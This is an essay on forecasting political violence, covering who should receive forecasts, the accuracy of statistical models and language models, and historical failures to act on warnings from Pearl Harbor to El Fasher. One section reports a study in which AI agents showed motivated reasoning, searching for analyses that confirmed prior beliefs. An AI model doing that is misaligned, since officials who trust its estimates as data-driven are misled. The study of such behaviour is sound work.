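Before the attack on Crocus City Hall, the United States warned the public about concerts and other large gatherings but, by its own account, gave the Russian government the name of the venue. Intelligence agencies have a routine for splitting information this way. The Department of Homeland Security's procedure, *Duty to Warn* (2018), includes a step for writing a "tearline", a passage that officials can pass on because it leaves out the secret sources behind it.

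Coarse public figures protect fewer people, however. Suppose a province has four towns of equal size, one with a 12 percent chance of attack this month and three that are safe. The forecaster publishes only the 12 percent for the province. A family that does not know which town is in danger would put its own risk at

12 / 4 = 3 percent.

The family in the earlier example would leave if told the risk was above 5 percent. Without access to the forecast, every such family stays, including those in the threatened town. The aid agencies would then have to help the people in danger leave, which they may not be able to do without revealing why.

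Anthropic already vets some users for other dangerous subjects. Its usage policy describes a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which people can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for conflict forecasts could check an aid agency's identity, funders and data storage. Knowing who was asking would also help the company deal with users who combine hundreds of answers into a detailed map. But the leak calculation shows that the list of recipients would have to stay short, and a short list would probably favour large international agencies over local groups that know the town better.

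Selected recipients may also use a forecast to protect only themselves. In December 1988 a caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The embassy in Moscow posted the warning for its staff, but officials did not tell the travelling public. On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Investigators concluded that the call was a hoax and its timing a coincidence. Anger over the selective warning still led to a "no double standard" policy, under which the State Department must tell American citizens about threats that it shares with the wider official community. If a forecaster adopted such a rule, an aid agency that received a forecast could not quietly evacuate its own staff and leave the residents behind.

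Delayed publication would allow outsiders to judge secret forecasts. Once the month is over, most forecasts about it can no longer help an attacker, so the forecaster can release them all, including the wrong ones. To prove that nobody has altered them, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash of each one on the day it makes the forecast. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing one digit of the text changes the code, so readers can recompute the code later and check that it matches. The forecaster should add random characters to the text first, because an attacker could otherwise try "10 percent", "20 percent" and so on until the code matched. Details that would expose an informant or an unrepaired weakness would have to stay secret for longer.

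A deadline for publication could pressure recipients to act. People who find security flaws in software often tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. A forecaster could likewise tell a government about a threat to a town, then tell aid agencies after three days and the public after a week. This would limit the harm from officials who do nothing with a warning, as foreign governments did over Sudan. It would not work if the government itself were planning the attack, because three days' notice would give it time to attack sooner. In that case the forecaster would have to warn someone else first, such as UN peacekeepers or the people of the town.

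## How accurate AI forecasts of political violence are

Who sees a forecast matters less when the forecast is poor, because it will do little to help an attacker or protect a family. Coups and new wars are hard to forecast accurately because they are so rare. Even if a system detects most of them, most of its alarms will usually be false.

### Alarms for rare events

Suppose a system watches 1,000 country-months (50 countries for 20 months, say), and two of them contain a coup. That is slightly below the recent African rate of nine coups in 3,240 country-months. The system has a recall of 80 percent, and it raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the months without a coup. On average, it produces

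0.8 × 2 = 1.6 hits and 0.05 × 998 = 49.9 false alarms,

so its precision is 1.6 / 51.5, or about 3 percent.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a coup from 0.2 percent to 3 percent. That is below the 5 percent risk at which the family in the earlier example should leave the city, so they should stay at home, but their neighbour, whose threshold is 1 percent, should go. To raise precision to 5 percent without missing more coups, the system's builders would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 3 percent.

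The percentage of correct answers is a bad measure here. This system is right in 95 percent of country-months, but a program that always answers "no coup" is right in 99.8 percent.

Precision also depends on how common the event is. If there were 20 coups in the 1,000 country-months, the same system would have 16 hits and 49 false alarms, a precision of 25 percent. Mueller and Rauh's forecasts of new conflicts, described earlier, had a precision of 16 percent at the lower cutoff, even though these outbreaks were much more common than coups because a single death from armed conflict counted as one. In some apparent false alarms, a warning may have prevented the violence.

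### The VIEWS prediction challenge

In 2023 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to compete at forecasting deaths in conflicts that involve a state (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*). Thirteen teams submitted 24 models, which made forecasts for every country, for 55 km squares in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

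The organisers asked for a probability for each possible number of deaths, because an average doesn't show whether there is a small chance of many deaths. A 60 percent chance of two deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them differently.

The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities. For every number *x*, it takes the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer, subtracts 1 if that came true and 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares over all values of *x*, and lower scores are better.

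For example, suppose a forecast gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101. It scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 if nobody dies and 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 if 101 people die. A more pessimistic forecast that gives no deaths and 120 deaths a 50 percent chance each scores 30 in both cases. The pessimistic forecast is better on average only if people die in more than about 36 percent of months. Because 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of months in the small squares have no deaths, the score favours models that give a high chance of no deaths nearly everywhere.

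One secondary measure was based on how much probability a model assigned to roughly the right number of deaths. Another was based on how wide the model's range of likely outcomes was and how far the actual number fell outside it.

Hegre and colleagues also scored some very simple forecasts, to show what a sophisticated model has to beat. These are their average scores for countries from 2018 to 2023:

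| Simple forecast | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nobody dies anywhere | 56.8 |
| Last month | The latest known month repeats, with a little random variation | 158.2 |
| Last 12 months | Each of the country's last 12 monthly totals is equally likely | 49.4 |
| World history | Random months from any country over the past 20 years | 56.2 |

A single-number forecast's score is the size of its error, so the first row means that about 57 people died in the average country-month. The "last month" forecast did badly mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679. It used the death tolls from October 2022 for every month of 2023, but the extremely deadly war in Ethiopia ended in November 2022.

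In February 2025, with four months of the forecast period left, PRIO reported that the "last 12 months" forecast, which it calls Conflictology, led the rankings for both countries and small squares. No competing model had done better, even though anyone could run this method in a spreadsheet. A model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius and another by Patrick Brandt were close behind for countries. The organisers added Conflictology after the challenge had started, though one team had already entered a model based on the same idea.

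A team at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich built the next-best models for small squares. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues report that, in their own evaluation, these models almost always beat simple forecasts based on past violence, but by tiny margins. They then simulated forecasts of varying quality and found that a tiny difference in score can reflect a large difference in quality, because almost every square has no deaths. Their models were clearly better where there was violence. Machine learning therefore seems to add something to a record of past deaths, but the typical user would notice little difference in most places.

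Entrants in an earlier VIEWS contest predicted the change in the number of deaths, and most did worse than a model that always predicted no change. In most places, deaths stay at zero from one month to the next, so a model that predicts change has many more chances to be wrong than right.

### Why new wars are harder to forecast

According to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, researchers have become much better at predicting that a war or a peace will continue. Even sophisticated models still miss cases where tensions intensify, or where violence spreads to a new region or dies down.

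Past deaths are a good guide to future violence in a country at war but, as Mueller and colleagues found, little help in one that has long been at peace. Forecasters can also use data on poverty and political institutions, but these change slowly, so they can show that one country is at more risk than another and hardly ever that a country is at more risk in March than in February. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out there. They add that very similar conditions have led to very different outcomes, and that models have few outbreaks to learn from.

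A forecasting method can rank well even if it cannot predict new wars. Conflictology, which led the VIEWS challenge, gives a 100 percent probability of no conflict deaths next month in any country that has had none for 12 months. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), a draft of the article on the contest, states that one competing model cannot predict any change in trend and that another cannot predict the outbreak of a conflict.

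These limits matter most in years when people most need a forecast. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, all four simple forecasts scored between 120 and 131. Conflictology, at 124, did slightly worse than a forecast of zero deaths everywhere.

In December 2025, PRIO listed the five conflicts that VIEWS forecast to be deadliest in 2026: Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. All five were already under way. The list did not include Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked two months later. VIEWS may still have given Iran a higher risk than usual.

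Even inside a known conflict zone, forecasts can cover far too large an area. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents ShapeFinder, a rival to the VIEWS model, gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many, so at most 37 percent of its predicted squares were correct. ShapeFinder predicted eight squares. The example comes from a competitor and covers one border for six months, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

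### Language models that knew only the country

A language model could in principle do better on new wars, because it can read about events that a dataset has no variable for. In the least favourable test, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B no news. The test covered 22 countries between 2020 and 2026. Each prompt contained only a country and a 30-day period, and the model had to predict whether deaths would exceed 130 percent of their recent level.

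Nemkova compared the models with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The regression used 11 facts about recent violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising, but not the country's name. Nemkova trained it on the earlier 60 percent of months in each country, then tested it and the models on the remaining 660 cases, 132 of which were escalations.

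The measure was F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Someone who answers yes to all 660 questions has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 20 percent, which gives an F1 of 0.333. Someone who always answers no has an F1 of zero, despite being right 80 percent of the time.

| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
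| Logistic regression | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 |
| Always yes | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.168 |

The regression performed best, but it was not a good warning system either. Its results for each group of countries imply that it correctly predicted 78 of the 132 escalations and raised about 178 false alarms.

Nemkova's main finding is that the language models sorted countries into types instead of forecasting. Llama answered yes to all 210 questions about seven countries, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, so its answers marked these countries as violent but gave no indication of when violence would escalate. GPT-4o answered no to all 120 questions about Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

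Nemkova links this to news coverage. Israel had about 220 times as many English-language articles per violent event as Myanmar, and models learn largely from English text. But the results for individual countries fit this explanation poorly. Llama also answered yes every month for Ukraine and Israel, and Israel had the most coverage per event of any country in the study. A simpler explanation is that Llama answered yes for countries it associated with fighting, regardless of how much news coverage they received. Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't establish the cause, because the companies do not publish their training data.

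When Nemkova gave the models the number of violent events in each of three earlier months, their scores fell. GPT-4o then raised 154 alarms and caught about 24 escalations, fewer than the 31 expected from picking 154 cases at random. Nemkova suggests that the models lacked a baseline for each country's normal level of violence, since 200 events in three months means something different in Myanmar than in South Sudan.

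The comparison with the regression was unfair because the question was about deaths, and the regression had recent data on deaths, while the models had only counts of events from an earlier period. The models also gave only yes-or-no answers, so nobody could check their calibration. OpenAI and Meta released the two models in 2024, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations. The study is good evidence against asking an old chatbot about a country by name and acting on the answer, but weak evidence about newer models that search the news.

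### Five newer models in the first week of the Iran war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave newer models far more information. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the day before the attack on Iran to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. At each moment, they gave five models the news published up to then. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, although the oldest were left out when the text became too long. The models gave a probability for each of 42 questions with checkable outcomes, such as whether Iran would retaliate.

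The score was 1 minus the average distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster would score 1 and someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.5.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |

The models did best on economics and logistics. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that insurers could close the Strait of Hormuz to shipping by cancelling their policies, even if Iran didn't physically block it. The models did worst on 3 March, when nine countries were involved and the questions were about whether the conflict would spread further. Their average score that day was 0.55, barely better than answering 50 percent every time, and Claude scored 0.35.

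The models also disagreed on political questions before the war. Claude's assessment on 27 February was that the American build-up had become too large to reverse without a loss of credibility, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress at the Geneva talks. All five models rated strikes as likely, but predicted a fairly quick settlement when asked how the crisis would end.

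Li and colleagues treat the scores as supporting evidence for a study of how the models reason, and there are good reasons for that. Their measure rewards exaggeration, unlike the Brier score. A model that believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect to score

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

if it states 70 percent, but 0.70 if it states 100 percent. So a high score on economics may partly reflect greater certainty. Some economic questions were also easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. There was no comparison with human forecasters or with base rates, and 42 questions about one war are much weaker evidence than 42 questions about different wars. A model that expected the war to grow would have been right about many of them at once.

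### Leakage

Li and colleagues chose the Iran war because it began after the models' training data ended. A model's training data may include reports that soldiers overthrew the president of Niger in July 2023. If someone asks that model to forecast Niger's politics as of June 2023, it may give a coup a high probability because of those reports. Researchers call it leakage when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before the test.

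A little leakage can make a useless forecaster look skilled. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of 30 out of 100 questions and answers 50 percent to the rest. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, clearly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50 percent to every question.

Researchers can't make a test on past events fair by telling a model to ignore what it knows. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which models told to pretend not to know an outcome did not behave as if they really didn't know it. A model that searches the web can also find an article published after the event, even if its training ended long before.

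The wording of a question can also leak information. One of Li and colleagues' questions for 27 February was whether "the announcement of Operation Epic Fury" signalled a broader conflict. This revealed that someone had announced a military operation, which the news up to that point may not have reported. People who write questions after a war has started know which questions turned out to matter.

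Nemkova's test period overlapped with both models' training data, and the study doesn't separate the months before that data ended from the months after. Any leakage from this overlap could only have made the models look better than they were, so it doesn't explain their poor results. Their scores on months after the training data ended might be even lower.

Statistical models have a similar problem, which Mittermaier and colleagues took unusual care to avoid. To forecast December 2018 from data up to October 2017, 14 months earlier, they trained a model only on cases up to August 2016, because the outcomes of later cases came after October 2017. They also chose the model's settings before the first test year. Another team in the VIEWS challenge chose how much history to use for each country by checking which amount scored best on the test years. This would have made its results for 2018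 to 2023 look better than they should, but it could not have improved its forecasts for the months from July 2024, which had not happened yet. Forecasting future events is the best protection against leakage, but researchers have to wait for the results, and by then newer models have often replaced the ones they tested.

### The same invasion under three names

Country names can also influence newer models that are given plenty of data. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents invented evidence about an invasion of an island in 2028: 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs. The agents had to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence and estimate the attacker's chance of decisive success, which Yang had set at 58 percent. They could write and run their own code.

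Yang changed only the names of the countries, so that China invaded Taiwan, Turkey invaded Cyprus, or "State A" invaded "State B". Each of the four agents analysed ten versions of the data five times under each pair of names, for 600 runs in all. Before the experiment, Yang asked the agents to compare the three invasions without any data, and all four rated Turkey more likely to succeed than China.

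Given the same numbers, the agents generally estimated a higher chance of success for Turkey than for China. Their yes-or-no answers on whether success was more likely than not also tended to change with the name. Because the true figure was 58 percent, a small change in the estimate was enough to change the answer. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose yes-or-no answers stayed largely the same under all three names. Yang found that it often applied a fixed rule to the data, whether or not the results supported its earlier beliefs.

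Letting the name affect the answer is sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows about Taiwan's defences should use that knowledge, and two forecasters with different knowledge can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Yang calls this Bayesian reasoning. It becomes motivated reasoning if the agent searches for an analysis method that gives the answer it already believed.

The evidence for motivated reasoning comes mainly from a medical version of the experiment, where the agents had to decide whether something caused throat cancer. When the data showed harm, all four agents kept working longer after finding the correct analysis if the supposed cause was a COVID-19 vaccine than if it was alcohol. When Yang reversed the data to show no harm, three of the four kept working longer if the supposed cause was alcohol. The signs of motivated reasoning were weaker in the invasion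 task.

Either kind of reasoning can mislead an official who thinks an estimate comes only from the data. The official could run the analysis twice, once with the real names and once with invented ones. The size of the gap would show how much of the estimate came from the model's own beliefs, but not which estimate was better. Clearer instructions also helped in the medical task. The agent GLM-5.2 found the vaccine harmful in 12 percent of runs at first, and in 46 percent after Yang specified what to measure and when each variable was recorded. It found alcohol harmful every time.

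### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a test that uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, found in 2024 that language models were much less accurate than expert forecasters. In 2025, Alur and colleagues reported that their system, which searches the news and combines several agents' answers, was as accurate on the same test as superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The system was still less accurate than betting market prices.

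Metaculus runs tournaments between bots and professional forecasters, and in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals beat the best bots by a clear margin. Metaculus also compared 65 bots that used the same prompt with different language models, to isolate the effect of the model. However, Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, based on answers from 39 developers after the autumn 2025 tournament, concludes that when everyone uses a leading model, the way developers build the rest of the bot makes a much larger difference. A bare chatbot can therefore be a much worse forecaster than a good bot that uses the same model.

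These headline results do not separate questions about conflict from other questions. The Metaculus tournament, for example, combines geopolitics with science, technology, health and AI. Suppose one question in ten is about political violence, and superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.10 on every subject. A bot that scored 0.09 on the other subjects and 0.19 on political violence would also average 0.10, so it would appear as accurate as the superforecasters even though its error on political violence was almost twice theirs.

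Establishing how accurately AI systems forecast political violence would require published scores for wars, coups and terrorist attacks separately, with enough questions on each. Getting enough questions is difficult because these events are rare. If a tournament asked 50 questions about possible coups, each with a 2 percent chance of happening, there would be one coup on average, and the ranking would depend mostly on which forecasters had given that coup a high probability.

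### Accuracy by event and time span

Longer periods make rare events easier to forecast. If a country's chance of a coup is 0.2 percent a month, its chance within a year is about 2.4 percent, so 1,000 country-years would contain about 24 coups. A system with the same recall and false-alarm rate as before would have 19 hits and 49 false alarms, which is a precision of 28 percent instead of 3 percent.

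Some forecasts have held up over much longer periods. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) compared forecasts that a team including Hegre had made in 2011 with what happened up to 2018. They judged the forecasts reasonably accurate overall, and better for major wars than for low-level conflict. This is encouraging for forecasts of which countries will be at war in a given year, though the researchers were partly judging their own work.

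The evidence supports different levels of trust for different forecasts:

| Event | Time span | How far to trust the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A current war continues | Next few months | Quite far, but past deaths alone do nearly as well |
| A current war escalates or ends | Next month | Not far, as even the better models raise many false alarms |
| A war starts in a peaceful country | One year | As a guide to which countries are at risk, not to when |
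| A war's economic effects | Days to weeks | Promising, on the evidence of one war |
| A war spreads, or its leaders negotiate | Days to weeks | Barely better than a coin toss at the most confusing moments |
| A coup | One month | Not enough to act on alone, unless acting is cheap |
| An attack | A particular day | Hardly at all without secret information |

The coup row is based on the calculation with invented rates, because none of these studies tested forecasts of coups. The last row is based on how unlikely an event is to fall on any single day, and Grok's correct date for the attack on Iran does little to change that assessment.

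Unfortunately, people need short-term forecasts for the most expensive precautions. A 28 percent chance of a coup within a year looks much more useful to the family than a 3 percent chance within a month. But to avoid a danger that could come at any time in the year, they would have to stay away for all of it. That would cost 12 months' income instead of one, and their threshold would rise from 5 percent to

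12 / (0.4 × 50) = 60 percent.

They should stay, but they could still use the yearly forecast to renew their passports, put some money aside and agree on where to meet.

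## Why accurate warnings are ignored or suppressed

Some sceptics think that better forecasts would save few lives, because governments already ignore accurate warnings. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University, warned for more than two years of a massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, which took place in October 2025. He later said that satellite data and computing power cannot by themselves generate "either political will or moral courage" (Sheera, 2026, *David Lammy ‘Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan’*).

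A warning prevents a massacre only if a forecaster sees it coming, someone with power receives the warning, that person acts, and the action works. Suppose the chances of these four steps are 50, 80, 10 and 25 percent. The share of massacres prevented is then

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1 percent.

A perfect forecaster would raise it to 2 percent, while officials who acted on 80 percent of warnings would raise it to 8 percent. With these invented numbers, the sceptics are right. But the steps affect each other, since officials are more likely to act on warnings from someone who is usually right. The numbers also depend on the event. Better forecasting could have added little in El Fasher, where the danger was obvious to specialists, but it could add a lot before a coup that would otherwise surprise everyone.

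Famous cases can also make officials look worse than they were. Suppose a ministry ignores 200 warnings of mass killing in a year, and 10 of them come true. An inquiry will find the 10 accurate warnings and probably won't look at the other 190. Whether the ministry was wrong depends on whether a 5 percent chance was above its threshold for acting.

### Pearl Harbor and the cost of every remedy

The study of failed warnings goes back to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Before Japan's attack in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages. In one they translated in October, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. In hindsight this looks like preparation for an air raid, but at the time it was one of many Japanese requests for information about ports, and other evidence pointed to attacks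 in Southeast Asia or on the Soviet Union.

Wohlstetter called the evidence of the coming attack on Pearl Harbor "signals" and all other information "noise". In her account, Washington had the signals but could not pick them out from the noise. Vague wording made things worse. In late November 1941, Washington warned Hawaii that war was near. The army's commander there thought the danger was sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

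Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that such failures are inevitable. He thought the worst mistakes usually came from the leaders who received intelligence and seldom from the people who collected it. He also found that each popular remedy had a cost:

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Assume the worst | Expensive false alarms, and preparations that may provoke the enemy |
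| Let every agency argue its own view | Leaders choose the view they already liked |
| Merge the agencies | Dissenting views disappear |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | Colleagues discount objections that someone has a duty to make |

False alarms can raise the standing of people who dismiss warnings, as happened in Israel in 1973. That spring, the chief of staff feared an Egyptian attack and called up some reserves, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came, which made the intelligence chiefs look wise. In October they again rated war as unlikely, but this time Egypt and Syria attacked.

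### From warning to decision

In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), Alexander George and Jane Holl took it as agreed that prevention needs early warning, and examined why early warning so often isn't enough. The failure to act on a warning that was received is now known as the warning-response gap. One cause is that leaders who take a warning seriously then have to decide how to respond, which gives them a reason to discount it. Another is timing, because leaders have many options six months before an attack, when the evidence is weak, but hardly any by the time it becomes strong, a few hours before.

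The Rwandan genocide shows both problems. In January 1994, an informant described a militia's plans to UN peacekeepers. He believed that its members could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. The peacekeepers' commander, Roméo Dallaire, told UN headquarters in New York that he intended to raid the militia's weapons stores within 36 hours. Headquarters refused to let him because it thought a raid went beyond his mandate. Officials there also remembered Somalia, where gunmen had killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers the previous June after an inspection of weapons stores. The informant's warning was beyond doubt only after the killing had begun, and the Security Council then cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. The genocide killed at least half a million people.

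Florian Otto, a German political scientist, examined the warnings about Rwanda and found that many were too vague, or came from sources with too little credibility, to count as warnings, although many writers have in retrospect described them as plentiful and clear. Dallaire's cable was much more specific than most.

Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Warning About War* (2020) treats warning as a form of persuasion. As Henry Kissinger reportedly put it, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." The book compares seven conflicts, from Rwanda in 1994 to Ukraine in 2014, to explain why officials believed some sources and dismissed others. It gives less weight to a lack of political will than most accounts do, and more to the relationship between the source and the recipient, the kind of conflict, and the political situation at the time.

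Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, however, think there are limits to how far intelligence services must persuade policymakers. They edited the 16 case studies reviewed in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025), and they separate failures to warn, where a service misses a threat or tells no one about it, from failures to act, where policymakers receive a warning and do nothing. A better AI forecaster can directly reduce only failures to warn.

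Israel's failure before 7 October 2023, when Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people, is hard to place in either group. According to The New York Times, Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary, because he and many colleagues believed that Hamas lacked the ability to carry it out. It is unclear whether the warning reached the country's leaders. Israeli military intelligence had created a devil's advocate office after 1973 and still had one at the time of the attack.

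Specific warnings seem to work best. Proctor reports that the 16 case studies generally support the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl's view that leaders mostly prevent attacks when they receive detailed, short-term warnings and are willing to listen. AI forecasts are less suited to giving such warnings, because they are much better at identifying countries at risk over a year than at predicting an attack on a given day. Long-range warnings can still be useful, as one of the cases shows. A government had passed a law because of general concern about foreign takeovers, and it used that law when a Russia-connected firm tried to buy an engine maker in Bergen. Yearly forecasts of coups or massacres could similarly help governments agree in advance on budgets, legal powers and evacuation plans.

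### Over-reaction

Meyer has also argued that governments can fail by doing too much as well as too little. A government over-reacts if it responds to a threat that is exaggerated or doesn't exist, or if it could have dealt with a real threat at much lower cost or risk. The best-known example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the World Health Organization correctly judged how far the virus would spread but was slow to make clear that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, so many countries did more than they needed to.

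In a small set of cases, Meyer found the same causes behind both kinds of failure. Institutions had learned the wrong lesson from the last crisis, they were organised to look for only one kind of threat, or leaders already knew what they wanted to do. The UN's caution in Rwanda after Somalia fits the first cause.

An inquiry into an ignored warning usually recommends more warnings and faster responses. If every inquiry does so, governments will eventually get more warnings than they can respond to, and they will waste money on false ones or stop responding. AI makes this more likely because it makes warnings easy to produce. American forces nearly overreacted to a false warning when they prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had made a mistake about its cargo.

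### Ignoring and suppressing

Officials ignore a warning when they receive it and do nothing, and suppress it when they block or weaken it for reasons other than doubt about its truth. By these definitions, the Israeli colonel did neither, because he considered the warning and honestly disagreed with it.

Suppressed warnings are harder to detect than ignored ones because a minister who receives a softened report will think the analysts saw little danger, and an inquiry may record that they failed to warn. Suppression is also hard to prove, since a manager who deletes a sentence can usually say the evidence was too thin.

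Officials sometimes record their reasons for ignoring or suppressing a warning. In May 1994, during the killing in Rwanda, a US Defense Department discussion paper advised caution about calling it genocide because a formal finding could commit the government "to actually 'do something'". The paper did not claim that the word was inaccurate.

### The warnings about El Fasher

Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), went to war on 15 April 2023. The New Arab's *UK Foreign Office 'ignored Sudan warnings', parliamentary committee hears* reports that MPs were told British Foreign Office officials had been "cautiously optimistic" ten days before the war that violence would not break out. A campaigner told the same MPs that people had been leaving the capital for weeks because they expected a war. Britain's first failure over Sudan was therefore that it did not foresee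 the war.

An analyst says that officials removed the word "genocide" from a British risk assessment of Sudan in 2023. That would be suppression if they did it to avoid the consequences of using the word, but ordinary editing if they did it because the evidence was weak.

By then, Raymond's lab was watching the RSF kill members of the Masalit ethnic group in West Darfur. The lab combined satellite images with public information, which let it see burned villages and moving vehicles. Raymond (2026), in *Written Testimony*, sets out what it concluded and when:

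- **July 2023.** The RSF would probably attack El Fasher and the camps around it, where as many as 1.5 million people had sought safety. Raymond asked the members of the UN Security Council to send peacekeepers from South Sudan within four months, before the roads dried out and the RSF's pickup trucks could use them. He admitted that they were unlikely to do it.
- **November 2023.** An assault was imminent.
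- **April 2024.** The RSF had burned nine villages west of the city, which meant that the siege had begun. The lab published this finding and went on to issue nearly 70 reports, about one every nine days.
- **October 2025.** The city fell. The UN's human rights office later concluded that at least 6,000 people had died in the first days of the massacre.

Raymond says the lab also privately briefed Foreign Office staff more than two dozen times. He told MPs that in 2024 officials asked the lab to warn them only once, when it was sure the city was falling. His account is in the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026), the record of a hearing in June. Kate Ferguson, who runs the charity Protection Approaches, told the committee about the same attitude, which she described as being told not to cry wolf.

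The officials had some reason to be wary. Almost two years passed between the lab's conclusion that an assault was imminent and the fall of the city, and a reader who has heard "imminent" for a year may stop believing it. But asking for a single warning at the moment of certainty makes things worse, because by then it is too late to do much. A probability avoids this problem. If the chance that the city would fall was 10 percent each month, the chance that it would fall within two years was

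1 − 0.9²⁴ = 92 percent.

A forecaster could have put the risk at 10 percent each month for two years without ever being wrong, and officials would have known from the start that they had to prepare.

On 26 September 2025, a month before the city fell, the lab told a British official at the UN that the RSF had vehicles in position to break through the last minefield. According to Raymond, the official despaired at the lack of options from London. The lab drafted a cable for the official to send, calling for contingency plans in case of a genocidal massacre. Raymond believes the official sent it but does not know.

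### Three explanations for one choice

In 2024 the Foreign Office wrote an internal paper with four options for protecting civilians in Sudan and chose the least ambitious, according to Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. The stronger options included an international mechanism to protect people from crimes against humanity and sexual violence. *UK aid to Sudan*, a review by Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, first brought the paper to public notice.

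People who followed the decision disagree about the reason for it. Arab News attributes it to cuts to the aid budget. Ferguson told MPs she did not think money was the cause. She blamed the lack of any strategy for preventing atrocities, and a reluctance in the Foreign Office's Sudan team to accept the very idea of atrocity prevention. Raymond blames Britain's ties with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which he says armed the RSF. The UAE denies arming the RSF.

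Raymond's most specific evidence is his account of a meeting at the Foreign Office on 15 May 2024. He says he told officials that his lab had tracked RSF phones, and that one had moved from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi in four hours when no commercial flight was available. The officials asked whether the lab would publish this. He understood that the government was under pressure from the UAE and wanted someone else to make the accusation. The lab refused because publishing would have revealed how it was tracking the RSF and ended its ability to predict attacks. It published evidence about weapons instead.

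The hearings and documents support some parts of the story much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Specialists warned of a massacre long before it happened | Documented: the lab published reports from April 2024 |
| The Foreign Office considered stronger options in 2024 | Documented: the aid watchdog refers to the paper |
| Ministers rejected those options | Disputed: the minister doubts that they ever saw them |
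| Officials removed "genocide" from a risk assessment | Alleged by one analyst |
| Officials asked for a single warning | Alleged by Raymond, with support from Ferguson |
| Britain stayed quiet to protect its ties with the UAE | Alleged by Raymond and rejected by the minister |
| The RSF killed as many as 60,000 people | The lab's estimate from satellite images, witnesses and media reports |

### The government's answer

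Baroness Chapman, the minister for development and Africa, gave evidence straight after Raymond and Ferguson, before she had read Raymond's statement. She said his explanation did not match her experience. She also said that about 12 countries were interfering in Sudan, and that publicly naming one of them can destroy any influence Britain has over it. She doubted that ministers had ever been offered a set of options on Sudan and not chosen the most ambitious one, and promised to correct the record if she was wrong. If she is right, officials made the choice without asking ministers, which Ferguson said would be undemocratic.

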